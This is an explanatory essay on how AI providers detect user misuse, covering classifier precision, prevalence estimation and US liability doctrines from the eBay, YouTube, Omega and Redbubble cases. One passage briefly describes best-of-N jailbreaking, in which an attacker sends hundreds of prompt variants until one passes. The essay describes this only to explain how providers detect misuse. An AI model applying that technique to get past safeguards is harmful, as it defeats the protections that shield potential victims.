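# When AI providers must act on misuse: signals from single accounts and signals from overall patterns

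## What a provider can know about misuse, and what it can do

AI providers are companies that let the public use their models, either through an app or through a programming interface (API) that other companies use to build products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. Most users are harmless, but some use the models to write phishing emails, run scams, break into other people's software or try to produce child sexual abuse material. Providers forbid these uses in their terms and look for violations.

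Providers find two kinds of evidence of misuse. An account-level signal is evidence that ties misuse to one identifiable account, such as a conversation in which someone asks for help with blackmail. An aggregate signal is evidence that misuse is happening somewhere among many accounts, without showing which. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives aggregate estimates of how much of ChatGPT's traffic shows signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, though these concern users in distress rather than users who do harm. A provider can close an account it has identified, but if an aggregate signal points to misuse in 0.1% of accounts, the provider must work out which ones they are before it can close them.

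### What a provider records

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says the company collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, and whatever the user types or uploads. The company also receives the IP address, device identifiers and times of use from the user's browser or device. It estimates a rough location from the IP address and gets further information from security partners. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content to prevent misuse. Separate agreements govern what business customers send through the API. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has a similar list.

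Providers also use classifiers, which are models that label a message, conversation or account as likely harmful or not. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human review. When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic ordinarily removes it from its storage within 30 days. But if its automated systems flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven.

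How long a provider keeps its records also limits what it can notice, because some misuse doesn't show in any single message. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. The full series is hard to mistake, even though each message alone might pass for an odd question. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses this example to explain why, since June 9, 2026, the company has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for organizations whose data it had previously agreed not to keep. The change lets Anthropic see such patterns but gives those organizations less privacy. By default, no employee can read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and every access is recorded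 in a log that they cannot alter.

### Accounts and people

Little of this information proves who is using an account. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* describes the basic check on a new Claude account, a six-digit code sent by text message, but a determined person can get more than one phone number. Government ID is the exception, but OpenAI asks for it only "occasionally", according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* limits the request to certain capabilities and checks. One actor (the person or organization behind one or more accounts) can therefore hold dozens of accounts, and organized groups have run networks of fraudulent accounts against Claude.

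Many people can also share a single account. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop's internet connection, which serves many people whom the internet provider cannot tell apart. Similarly, if a developer builds a tutoring app on one API account and 50,000 students send prompts through it, the model's provider may see a single customer.

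OpenAI's partial remedy is the "safety identifier", a string that stands for one end user. The developer makes it by hashing (irreversibly scrambling) a username or email address, so that OpenAI can tell one student from another without learning who either is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but does not require them. For visitors who haven't logged in, a developer can send a session ID instead, though this presumably does little to show whether the same visitor came back the next day. *Build with child safety in mind* goes further and advises developers to associate every upload with a user. Developers benefit from complying because OpenAI can then act against one student and leave the tutoring app running.

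An account may therefore belong to one person, serve a company with thousands of users, or be one of forty that the same actor controls. The effect of a ban depends on which of these it is.

### Levels of knowledge

American courts distinguish several states of mind when they decide whether a company is liable for what its users did. The table uses phishing as its example throughout.

| State of mind | What it means | An AI provider in that state |
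| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalized knowledge | Knowing that some users misuse the service, but not who or in which instance | A monthly sample shows that about one account in 1,000 writes phishing emails. |
| Constructive knowledge | Having reason to know, so that the law treats the party as knowing | Three victims named the same account in complaints that nobody opened. |
| Willful blindness | Suspecting a fact strongly and deliberately avoiding confirmation | An executive who suspects a large customer of phishing tells staff to stop logging its prompts. |
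| Specific knowledge | Knowing of a particular act, item or user | A reviewer has read the phishing emails that one account produced. |
| Intent | Meaning the misuse to happen | The provider advertises its model to phishing gangs. |

This ordering mixes how particular the known fact is ("generalized" or "specific") with whether the company should have known a fact it never confirmed ("constructive") or deliberately avoided confirming it ("willfully blind"). A company can have reason to know about one account, or only about a problem in general, and the difference can decide a case. In *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc.* (2010), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a general reason to know about counterfeit jewelry on the site was not enough for liability, and required knowledge of particular listings.

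The leading test for willful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a patent case decided by the U.S. Supreme Court (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. In that case, a manufacturer called Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB. It copied an overseas model, and its chief executive knew that such models usually carry no US patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer for an opinion on its right to sell the fryer, but did not tell the lawyer it was a copy. The Court held that this conduct was enough for a jury to find both conditions met. Recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, does not satisfy the test. Neither does negligence, which means not knowing of such a risk when one should have. The Court also rejected the lower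 court's standard, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, as too loose. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, thought even the stricter test went too far, because someone who believes a thing is probable can still honestly conclude that it is false.

For AI providers, much depends on the second condition, deliberate action to avoid learning the facts. A provider that never builds a detector may be negligent or reckless. One that builds a detector, dislikes the first results and dismantles it is closer to willful blindness. Agreements to retain no data are harder to classify. The provider has chosen not to see what customers do, but it did so to protect their privacy and usually without suspecting the customer in question, so this is probably not willful blindness under the *Global-Tech* test.

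The table lists intent last, although intent isn't a higher degree of knowledge. A provider can know exactly what a user is doing and wish the user would stop. In *Cox*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that contributory copyright liability requires intent, and it refused to infer intent from knowledge alone.

### A worked example: one million accounts

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are misusing the service. Its classifier flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of harmless ones (a 1% false-positive rate).

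The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 guilty accounts and 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent ones. Of the 10,890 flagged accounts, 900 are guilty, so the classifier's precision is 8.3%. The classifier is decent by ordinary standards, since a flagged account is 83 times as likely to be guilty as an account picked at random. But there are so many innocent accounts that even 1% of them is about ten times the number of guilty accounts.

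The same list gives a good estimate of the total. Write *m* for the true share of misusers, *f* for the share of accounts flagged, *s* for the share of misusers that the classifier catches and *e* for its false-positive rate. Flags come from two groups:

f = s × m + e × (1 − m)

Solving for *m* gives

m = (f − e) / (s − e)

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it. Here it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1% of accounts (1,000). The number of flags would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 104, and dividing by 0.89 gives a sampling error of about 117 accounts. The provider can therefore estimate the number of misusing accounts to within roughly 12%, even though any single flagged account is still probably innocent.

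The estimate depends on the provider knowing its false-positive rate very accurately. The next table keeps the 10,890 flags and the 90% catch rate fixed and varies only the true false-positive rate.

| True false-positive rate | Misusing accounts implied by the same flags |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95% | about 1,560 |
| 1.00% | 1,000 |
| 1.05% | about 440 |
| 1.09% | none |

An error of 0.05 percentage points removes more than half of the misusers from the estimate. The catch rate matters far less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only to about 1,130.

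Having more accounts does not help, either. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) makes this point about medical surveys. However many people researchers test, some uncertainty remains because they measured the test's own error rates on a limited number of known cases. To reduce that uncertainty, the provider has to check accounts by hand. With 10,000 accounts that it knows to be harmless, it could measure a 1% false-positive rate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. That error alone amounts to about 1,100 accounts, more than the whole estimate. Halving it takes about 40,000 accounts known to be harmless.

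A Covid-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, ran into this problem. It measured a prevalence of 1.5% with a test whose false-positive rate in calibration was 0.5%. When *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalyzed the data to include uncertainty about the test, the probability distribution for prevalence had a second peak at zero. The two rates are much closer in the AI example, where the false-positive rate is 1% and the flagged share is 1.089%. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures on distressed users, saying that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

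A provider can estimate changes in misuse more reliably than the amount of misuse, as long as the false-positive rate stays steady. An error in its estimate of that rate then cancels out when it compares months, so a rise from 10,890 flags to 11,780 means about 1,000 more misusers whether the true false-positive rate is 1% or 1.05%. But a popular new course on computer security could raise the false-positive rate and produce the same increase in flags with no new misuse.

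A provider can also get an aggregate signal by drawing a random sample and labeling it carefully. Plain random sampling is inefficient when misuse is rare, since a sample of 10,000 accounts would contain only about ten that are misusing the service. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a content platform's system that samples risky and widely seen items more often without biasing the result. The usual method is to weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item fifty times as likely to be selected counts for a fiftieth as much. A language model then labels the sample, and the team checks its labels against a reference set. Because the labeling model also makes mistakes, the correction above is needed here too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies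 the same formula to AI judges, with error rates estimated from a calibration set.

Manickavasagam's system also uses one daily sample to produce separate estimates by viewers' location, content age and part of the product. Breakdowns like these can gradually narrow an aggregate signal from "some accounts somewhere" to, for example, "new API accounts in one country that mostly send code", until the segment is small enough for someone to review by hand.

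A second check can identify individual accounts faster. If the provider runs another test on the 10,890 flagged accounts, with the same error rates and with mistakes independent of the first test's, 810 guilty accounts and about 100 innocent ones remain. Precision rises from 8.3% to 89%. That independence is hard to achieve, because a second classifier trained on the same examples would probably wrongly flag the same crime novelists and security teachers as the first. A person who reads the whole conversation is a better candidate for the second check.

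Precision affects which level of knowledge a provider has. At 8.3% precision, it is a stretch to say that the provider believes any given flagged account is probably guilty. One more check raises precision to 89%, and it is then hard to deny that the provider believes this. The Court in *Global-Tech* put no figure on "high probability", but 89% would meet any plausible threshold, and the provider decides whether to run the check.

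### What a provider can do, and what a mistake costs

The least targeted response is to change the service for everyone, by training the model to refuse a type of request, withdrawing a feature, or adding a delay. The provider doesn't need to identify suspects to do this, so an aggregate signal is enough. A mistaken change makes the service slightly worse for all users, and mostly affects those with honest reasons to ask for what the model now refuses. If the estimate of 1,000 misusers came from a misjudged false-positive rate, the change made the service worse for everyone while preventing little misuse. Some changes do little harm to ordinary users, though. OpenAI tested summaries that help ChatGPT recognize risk that builds up over time, and found that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them.

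A provider can also investigate. At ten minutes per account, reviewing the 10,890 accounts on the list would take about 1,800 hours, or a year of one reviewer's time. It would also intrude on the privacy of 9,990 people who had done nothing wrong, because strangers would read their conversations. Even a flag that nobody follows up can stay on record, since Anthropic's rules allow it to keep scores for up to seven years. But if a provider investigates too little, it has to act on weak evidence or leave the guilty accounts alone.

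Providers can restrict an account to different degrees. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a mild restriction for API users. When monitoring picks up potential abuse, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, then release it or stop the request. For violations in which it has high confidence, it can block one end user's access to the model. Anthropic has an intermediate measure, an identity check. Since July 8, 2026, its policy has allowed it to demand government ID and a selfie from some users. The Next Web, in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, reported that the company aims this at a small group whose accounts it has flagged but not banned. A mistaken ID check is more intrusive than a mistaken delay of a few seconds, because it asks an innocent person for a scan of their face.

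A mistaken ban can take away a tool someone works with every day, or cut off an entire company if the account belongs to a developer. Banning all 10,890 accounts on the list would ban about eleven innocent accounts for each guilty one and still leave the 100 misusers the classifier missed. Anthropic offers an appeal form, so some of these errors can be reversed. A correct ban also does less good when the misuser can open another account the same afternoon.

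The last response is to tell the authorities. OpenAI allows itself to share personal data with them when it determines, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law, and also to protect the safety of the public. Anthropic's older policy permits disclosure to protect anyone's health or safety. Both kinds of error do the most harm here. A false report can send the police to the home of someone who was writing a thriller, which an appeal can't undo, and a failure to report a real threat can leave a victim without warning. An aggregate signal, such as an estimate that 0.1% of customers are misusing the service, may interest a regulator but is little use to the police because it doesn't identify anyone.

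### Liability, duty and policy

Whether a provider "has to" act on what it knows is really three questions, and public argument tends to run them together.

Liability concerns whether a court can hold the provider responsible for harm that a user has already done. The levels of knowledge, and intent, matter here. Duty concerns what the law requires the provider to do. A statute can require a company to assess risks or file reports, and penalize it for failing to, even if no court would hold it responsible for a user's crime. Policy is what the provider does under its own rules, for its own reasons.

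A provider's legal duty to act on misuse often differs from its business incentive to do so. eBay escaped liability in the *Tiffany* case, yet it had spent millions of dollars on removing counterfeits. The Second Circuit thought the risk of losing cheated buyers gave eBay reason enough to do this, but granted in a footnote that fees from undetected fakes created an opposing incentive. AI providers have similarly mixed motives, because misuse hurts their reputation but misusers pay for subscriptions.

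A legal rule can also encourage an action without making it a duty. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives internet services a safe harbor, a defense against certain copyright claims, if they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts. In *Cox*, the U.S. Supreme Court read this provision as only a defense, so a service without such a policy loses the protection but does not become liable merely for lacking one.

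A policy of close monitoring turns a provider's generalized knowledge of misuse into specific knowledge, which weakens its legal position wherever liability depends on specific knowledge. A company worried only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to monitor less. The doctrine of willful blindness limits this strategy only for a company that already strongly suspects misuse and takes steps to avoid confirming it. It probably doesn't apply to a company that never built a classifier to detect misuse.

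## eBay and YouTube: courts on platform-wide knowledge

The leading American cases on generalized knowledge concern counterfeit jewelry on eBay and pirated video on YouTube. Each company had seen estimates suggesting that a large share of certain material on its site was unlawful. Courts held that this knowledge alone did not make either company responsible, because it did not identify the specific listings or clips to remove.

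### The Inwood test

The jeweler Tiffany sued eBay in 2004 because users were selling fake Tiffany silver jewelry on the site. The sellers were infringing the trademark, but Tiffany wanted to hold eBay liable too, for contributory infringement, which means knowingly or intentionally helping someone else to infringe.

The test for when a supplier is responsible for its customers' trademark infringement comes from *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1982. Ives, a drug company, accused generic drug makers of causing pharmacists to pass off their copies as Ives's own product. The Court said a supplier is responsible if it intentionally induces infringement, or if it keeps supplying its product to someone "whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Lower courts later extended the test from products to places, such as flea markets, and then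 to online services with enough control over the means their users use to infringe.

Judge Richard Sullivan (2008), in *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v. eBay Inc*, found that eBay had that control. It ran the software, screened listings, took a fee from each sale and told its top jewelry sellers that "Tiffany & Co." was a good keyword. Tiffany did not argue that eBay had induced the counterfeiting, so the outcome depended on what eBay knew or had reason to know.

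Tiffany also proposed a broader standard, under which a business is liable if it can reasonably anticipate infringement and fails to take reasonable precautions. An aggregate signal could have been enough under that standard. Judge Sullivan rejected the standard because the Supreme Court had called reasonable anticipation a "watered down" version of the test.

### What Tiffany told eBay

Tiffany wrote to eBay in 2003 to complain of a "deluge" of counterfeits. In 2004 Tiffany had paralegals search the site for "Tiffany" and "sterling" and buy 186 pieces. Its own quality inspectors judged 73.1% counterfeit and 5% genuine, and could not determine whether the rest were genuine. When Tiffany repeated the test in 2005 with 139 pieces, 75.5% were counterfeit.

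The sample of 186 wasn't random, so it lacked the margin of error of about six or seven percentage points that a random sample of that size would have had. Tiffany's survey expert admitted that some listings had no chance of selection, which meant nobody could calculate a margin of error or generalize from the results. The buyers used the same search terms that Tiffany used to hunt for fakes. Tiffany also stopped reporting suspicious listings to eBay during the purchases, which left up fakes that eBay would normally have removed. Both choices probably raised the percentage of fakes. The buyers made other mistakes, such as shopping in the week before Valentine's Day when the plan ruled out holiday periods.

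Sullivan therefore gave the percentages little weight, but he still found that a "significant portion" of the Tiffany jewelry on eBay was counterfeit. eBay's own expert conceded that at least 30% probably was, and no one seriously disputed that eBay had generalized knowledge of the counterfeiting.

Tiffany also claimed that anyone listing five or more Tiffany pieces was almost certainly selling fakes, and asked eBay to ban such listings. The trial evidence gave this rule little support. Tiffany's chief executive called it a "shorthand solution", some sellers had offered genuine pieces in lots of five or more, and Tiffany's own stores had at one point raised their limit to 25 items per customer. The test purchases did not measure whether large lots were fake more often than small ones. In classifier terms, Tiffany was asking eBay to act on a flag whose precision no one had measured.

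### What eBay did

eBay acted on reports about particular listings. Tiffany reported 284,149 listings between 2003 and September 2007, and eBay's practice was to remove a reported listing within 24 hours. It removed 70 to 80% within 12 hours. It also told the bidders, refunded the seller's fees and sometimes reimbursed buyers who could show that they had received a fake.

eBay ran its own "fraud engine", which applied more than 13,000 rules to new listings, including about 90 keywords specific to Tiffany, and flagged thousands of listings a day for staff to review. The software could catch a listing with "faux Tiffany" in the title, but it couldn't detect whether a bracelet was silver of the right quality with the mark in the right place, and eBay never saw the goods.

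eBay suspended hundreds of thousands of sellers a year, tens of thousands of them for suspected infringement. It usually waited for a third violation, but it would suspend a seller at once if selling fakes appeared to be the only reason the seller had come. Tiffany wanted a permanent suspension after a single report. Sullivan thought eBay's caution was reasonable, since a report stated only Tiffany's good-faith belief, Tiffany had sometimes been wrong, and some sellers lived on their eBay income.

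Suspended sellers could return under new names. Tiffany identified 178 people who it said had done so, and 17 of them appeared on its list five or more times. It found only 23 cases of a reported seller reappearing under the same name. The judge noted that both groups were small relative to the 284,149 reported listings. That makes eBay look somewhat better than it should, because it compares people with listings and counts only the returning sellers Tiffany recognized.

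### Why general knowledge was not enough

Sullivan ruled for eBay, partly because of the wording of *Inwood*. The Supreme Court had written of supplying a product to "one whom" the supplier knows to be infringing, which suggests an identifiable person. He also relied on an older case in which Coca-Cola sued the maker of a rival drink, Polar Cola, because bartenders were pouring it for customers who had ordered rum and Coke. Coca-Cola's lawyers told the rival company's president that their investigators had found 82 bars doing this. But they didn't name the bars or ask him to take any particular step, and the court held that the notice was too vague to give his company knowledge.

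His other main reason was the effect on honest sellers. Trademark law does not let Tiffany stop people from reselling genuine Tiffany jewelry, but in 2004 Tiffany had asked eBay to ban all sales of its silver. If general notice were enough, a brand could use complaints about fakes to shut down the lawful second-hand market that competed with its stores.

On appeal, Tiffany called the distinction between general and specific knowledge "false". It argued that the court should ask whether everything eBay knew, taken together, revealed a substantial problem that eBay had failed to act on. The Second Circuit disagreed and required "some contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing". It drew support from a footnote in the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on home video recorders that described *Inwood* as concerned with "identified individuals". The court acknowledged that the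 footnote was not binding, but it was the only guidance the Supreme Court had given on the point. The Supreme Court then declined to review the case. Satterthwaite (2010), in *Analyzing the U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Review Tiffany v. eBay*, concluded that this left eBay with no duty to prevent counterfeit sales until someone brought a specific instance to its attention.

General knowledge did matter to another of Tiffany's claims, that eBay's advertising was misleading. eBay had advertised Tiffany jewelry on its own pages and through search engines. The Second Circuit said that whether eBay knew which listings were fake had little bearing on whether those advertisements misled people. An advertisement may not imply that all the goods on a site are genuine when a sizeable proportion are not. The court suggested that a disclaimer might be enough to fix this. A company can add a disclaimer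 without identifying anyone, so an aggregate signal gives it enough information to act. eBay still won when the claim went back to the trial court. Tushnet (2010) recounts that none of Tiffany's evidence showed that eBay's advertisements had misled any consumer.

### YouTube and the copyright safe harbor

Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube in 2007. The English Premier League and other copyright owners brought a parallel suit, and the two suits together covered about 79,000 clips. YouTube relied on the safe harbor in section 512(c) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects services that store material for their users.

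A service loses this protection if it knows that material is infringing, or is "aware of facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent" (red-flag knowledge), and does not remove the material promptly. It must also act on proper takedown notices from copyright owners and have the repeat-infringer policy that section 512(i) requires.

YouTube employees surveyed the site and estimated that 75 to 80% of streams contained copyrighted material. That figure doesn't exactly measure infringement, because an owner may have agreed to the upload. Credit Suisse, which advised Google when it bought YouTube, came closer by estimating that more than 60% of the content was "premium" copyrighted material and that only 10% of this was authorized. Those figures imply that at least 54% of the site's content was unauthorized premium material.

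Judge José Cabranes (2012), writing for the Second Circuit in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, held that estimates like these were not enough on their own. He reasoned that the statute requires a service with knowledge of infringement to remove "the material", which it can do only if it knows which material is infringing. If general awareness triggered the duty, the service would have to do something else, such as take commercially reasonable steps against infringement, and he found no such "amorphous obligation" in the text.

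The copyright owners replied that this left the red-flag provision with no purpose, because a red flag that had to point to a particular clip would be the same as actual knowledge. Cabranes answered that actual knowledge depends on what the service itself believed, while red-flag knowledge depends on whether the facts it was aware of would have made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. If an employee watches a full match with the broadcaster's logo in the corner and never thinks about copyright, the employee has no actual knowledge of infringement, but the service may well have red-flag knowledge of that one video.

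Section 512(m) adds that the safe harbor does not depend on a provider "monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity". A provider that knows infringement is common therefore doesn't lose the protection by not looking for it.

YouTube nonetheless lost at this stage, because its staff had written about particular clips. In 2005 one founder, Chad Hurley, wanted to reject some Bud Light commercials, but another, Jawed Karim, restored all 28. Karim also wanted to keep a CNN clip of the space shuttle until the company was "bigger and better known". In March 2006 he reported that episodes of *South Park*, the *Daily Show* and other programs were on the site, and recommended removing "blatantly illegal" content before anyone complained. Cabranes concluded that a jury could find from these messages that YouTube had specific knowledge, and sent the case back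 to determine whether any of those clips were in the lawsuit.

He also sent a separate condition of the safe harbor back to the lower court. A service may not profit directly from infringing activity that it has "the right and ability to control", even if it doesn't know about particular items. Control here means more than being able to delete a clip. The opinion's example is a service that gave its users detailed instructions on layout and content and refused access to those who didn't comply. A company that shapes what its users do this closely can lose the safe harbor even if it hasn't identified any infringers.

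Back in the trial court, YouTube (2013) argued that it had neither actual nor red-flag knowledge of infringement in any of Viacom's clips. Judge Louis Stanton agreed in April 2013 and ruled for the company again. Viacom had conceded that it could not show what YouTube knew about each clip, and wanted YouTube to prove that it hadn't known. Stanton answered that if neither side could sort through so much material, this only showed why Congress had left it to copyright owners to identify infringements. He also found no willful blindness. Some evidence showed that employees knew where infringing clips were likely to be, but they would still have had to search for them.

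### Willful blindness on a platform

Both decisions make an exception for a company that deliberately avoids learning about infringement. The Second Circuit said in *Tiffany* that a service with reason to suspect infringement may not shield itself from learning of particular transactions "by looking the other way". In *Viacom*, Cabranes applied the same rule to the copyright safe harbor. He held that section 512(m) limits the rule but does not abolish it, since a duty not to avoid the facts is not a duty to monitor.

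eBay fell outside the exception because it had followed up the reports it received. Tiffany objected that eBay had never investigated how much counterfeit Tiffany jewelry was on the site. eBay had not even counted the Tiffany listings it removed, or the sellers it suspended for infringement. Sullivan called this "immaterial", because without specific knowledge eBay had no duty to search.

Under the *Global-Tech* test, courts consider whether a defendant deliberately avoided learning a fact that it thought highly probable. In the deep fryer case, that fact was the competitor's patent on the fryer. On a platform, the relevant fact is harder to identify. eBay already knew that some sellers were dealing in fakes, so it could not have been avoiding that fact. It did not know which sellers they were, and two federal appeals courts have since treated this kind of ignorance differently.

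### Omega and Redbubble

The defendant in *Omega* was 375 Canal, LLC, the landlord of a building on Canal Street in Manhattan where vendors had sold counterfeits for years. New York City had sued the landlord over the counterfeits in 2006 and 2009, and it had settled both times and accepted warrantless police inspections. In December 2010 the police arrested a man for selling a fake Omega watch in the building. Omega's parent company wrote to the landlord, whose lawyer replied that the offending tenant was gone. In May 2012 Omega's investigator bought another fake watch there. At trial Omega offered evidence that the tenant may have stayed until 2012, and that in the meantime the landlord had not put up warning signs, walked through the building or looked for hidden compartments. The jury awarded Omega $1.1 million.

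In *Omega SA et al. v. 375 Canal, LLC*, the landlord argued that Omega should have been required to name a vendor to whom the landlord kept leasing space while knowing that the vendor sold fakes. Judge Steven Menashi (2021) rejected this argument for the Second Circuit. He read *Tiffany* as allowing liability where a defendant is willfully blind to who the infringers are, and such a defendant by definition can't name them. The court also approved the trial judge's jury instructions, which defined willful blindness as having reason to suspect counterfeiting and deliberately failing to investigate. The jury could treat serious and widespread counterfeiting as a sign that the landlord knew about it.

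Redbubble runs a website where people upload designs and customers buy them printed on shirts, stickers and other goods. The clothing company Brandy Melville sued Redbubble over items that used Brandy Melville's trademarks. According to the law firm Finnegan, Brandy Melville argued that a general awareness of infringement obliged Redbubble to take reasonable corrective action, while Redbubble argued that willful blindness requires knowledge of specific infringers or instances. In *Y.Y.G.M. SA v. Redbubble, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit agreed with Redbubble on the standard, holding that general knowledge of infringement, even of the plaintiff's own trademarks, is not enough to show willful blindness. It sent the case back for the trial court to apply that standard.

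The courts agree that a company isn't liable merely because it knows some users infringe. They differ on what it must suspect before a court can call it willfully blind. Suppose a marketplace learns from a sound survey that a third of the handbags on its site are fake. Nobody has named a seller, and the marketplace orders its staff not to look up who is selling the fakes. Under *Omega*, a jury could find that the marketplace was willfully blind to the sellers' identities. Under *Redbubble*, the handbag maker would probably lose unless it could point to a particular seller or sale the marketplace knew of.

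*Omega* and *Redbubble* also describe the required state of mind differently. The *Omega* jury had to find only that the landlord had "reason to suspect" counterfeiting, whereas under *Redbubble* the company must have actually believed that infringement was likely. A deliberate failure to investigate was enough under the *Omega* instructions, while *Redbubble* follows *Global-Tech* in requiring deliberate actions to avoid learning of the infringement.

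It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Reed Smith's *Specific knowledge is necessary for online marketplaces to be liable* counts the Second Circuit among the courts that reached conclusions similar to *Redbubble*. That description fits *Tiffany* but fits *Omega* less well. The landlord in *Omega* also knew of one specific sale, the one that led to the 2010 arrest, so Omega might have had an argument even under the Ninth Circuit's rule. And a single building is much easier to search than a website like eBay, which carries 100 million listings at a time.

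The Ninth Circuit's version of willful blindness has a logical difficulty. The doctrine is supposed to substitute for knowledge that a defendant avoided getting, so it adds very little if a plaintiff must first prove that the defendant knew of a specific infringer. It makes more sense if it covers a company that suspects a particular seller and avoids confirming the suspicion, but that reading still leaves out a company that makes sure it never has a particular seller to suspect.

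In a companion case brought by the game company Atari, the Ninth Circuit (2023) again required specific knowledge of "infringers or instances of infringement". Most of Atari's evidence concerned infringement on the site in general, and Redbubble had removed the listings Atari reported. In *Brandy Melville*, the judges wrote that removing reported listings and acting against repeat infringers "may well be sufficient" to avoid a finding of willful blindness. In *Ninth Circuit Highlights the Messy Law of Contributory Trademark Infringement Online*, Goldman was unimpressed by the phrase "may well" and wrote that it sounded like a question for a jury.

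### Would general notice force services to remove lawful goods?

The fear for honest sellers is strongest when a service can respond only by removing everything. The table shows how many lawful items the service would then remove for each unlawful one. It counts items as lawful unless the estimate classes them as unlawful, and includes the earlier example of an AI provider with misuse in 0.1% of accounts.

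| Estimate | Share unlawful | Lawful items removed for each unlawful one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiffany's 2004 test purchases | 73.1% | 0.4 |
| Credit Suisse on YouTube | 54% | 0.9 |
| eBay's expert, lowest figure | 30% | 2.3 |
| AI provider in the earlier example | 0.1% | 999 |

The courts' worry is very strong for an AI provider, since closing every account to stop one in a thousand would be absurd, but it is less obvious for eBay. If Tiffany's percentage had been reliable, any silver listing that Tiffany's search turned up would probably have been fake, and eBay would have had better evidence against that listing than a flag from the classifier in the earlier example, which had 8.3% precision. The courts still wouldn't have called this specific knowledge. One defense of their position is that an honest seller can answer a complaint about her own bracelet, with a receipt, for instance,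 but can't rebut a percentage.

Services also have milder options than mass removal. By late 2006 eBay was delaying new listings of some brands for 6 to 12 hours so staff could check them, and it had restricted short auctions and cross-border sales. These steps slow honest sellers down but still let them sell. The danger to lawful trade is therefore a good argument against a duty to remove listings on general notice, but a weaker one against a duty to investigate.

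Cabranes had a different objection, that nobody could say what such a duty required. This is a real difficulty, but courts deal with similar ones all the time. His own reading of the red-flag provision depends on what would have been obvious to a reasonable person, which isn't a precise standard either.

### Who should do the searching?

Tiffany and the trade groups that supported it argued that eBay would have no incentive to look for fakes if it was liable only for listings that others reported. They said brands would then have to watch eBay, and many sites like it, "24 hours a day, and 365 days a year".

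eBay's record is some evidence against this, since it spent as much as $20 million a year on safety without a legal duty to. But the incentive that the Second Circuit relied on, the risk of losing cheated buyers, depends on the kind of harm. A buyer who receives a fake bracelet blames eBay, whereas a viewer who finds a free episode of *South Park* is delighted. YouTube's founders discussed keeping popular clips up until somebody objected, as one would expect when the victims aren't the customers. Phishing with an AI model is closer to YouTube's situation, because the person who loses money is usually a stranger to the provider.

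In *Viacom*, YouTube's monitoring weakened its legal position. Karim's report became evidence against the company, while the site-wide surveys did much less damage. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should measure the total amount of misuse and avoid writing down examples.

The cost of searching was at issue in *Tiffany*. Between 2004 and 2006, Tiffany devoted the equivalent of 1.15 to 1.6 full-time employees to monitoring eBay, and in 2003 it budgeted less than 0.05% of its net sales for fighting counterfeits. Sullivan found that Tiffany could have caught more fakes by spending more, and that it had not proved eBay could do the work more cheaply. He added that such proof would not have mattered, because existing law required trademark owners to police their own marks. He left it to policymakers to decide whether that law was still adequate.

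Tiffany and eBay each had information the other lacked. Tiffany could sometimes spot a fake from a photograph, while eBay had its sellers' registration details, IP addresses and feedback. Tiffany's data-mining expert, Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, proposed that eBay combine such data into a "suspiciousness score" and act against sellers instead of listings, much as an AI provider now scores accounts. Under questioning he conceded that his score could not identify counterfeits, that it relied partly on Tiffany's own five-or-more rule, and that counterfeiters would adapt to it. He also didn't know how it would affect eBay's systems. eBay's deputy general counsel testified that its servers had crashed under existing loads, and the judge accepted that the company could not have introduced all its later measures at once at an earlier date.

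Much of this reasoning does not apply to a company that can easily search its own records. eBay never saw the goods sold on its site, but an AI provider has the phishing email for as long as it keeps the conversation. It also has the account data, so it holds both kinds of information that were split between eBay and Tiffany. Tiffany could browse eBay and Viacom could watch YouTube, but someone who receives a phishing email can't tell which account was used to write it, or often even that a model wrote it. A rule that requires a company to act only after victims report particular items works poorly when victims have no way to find those items.

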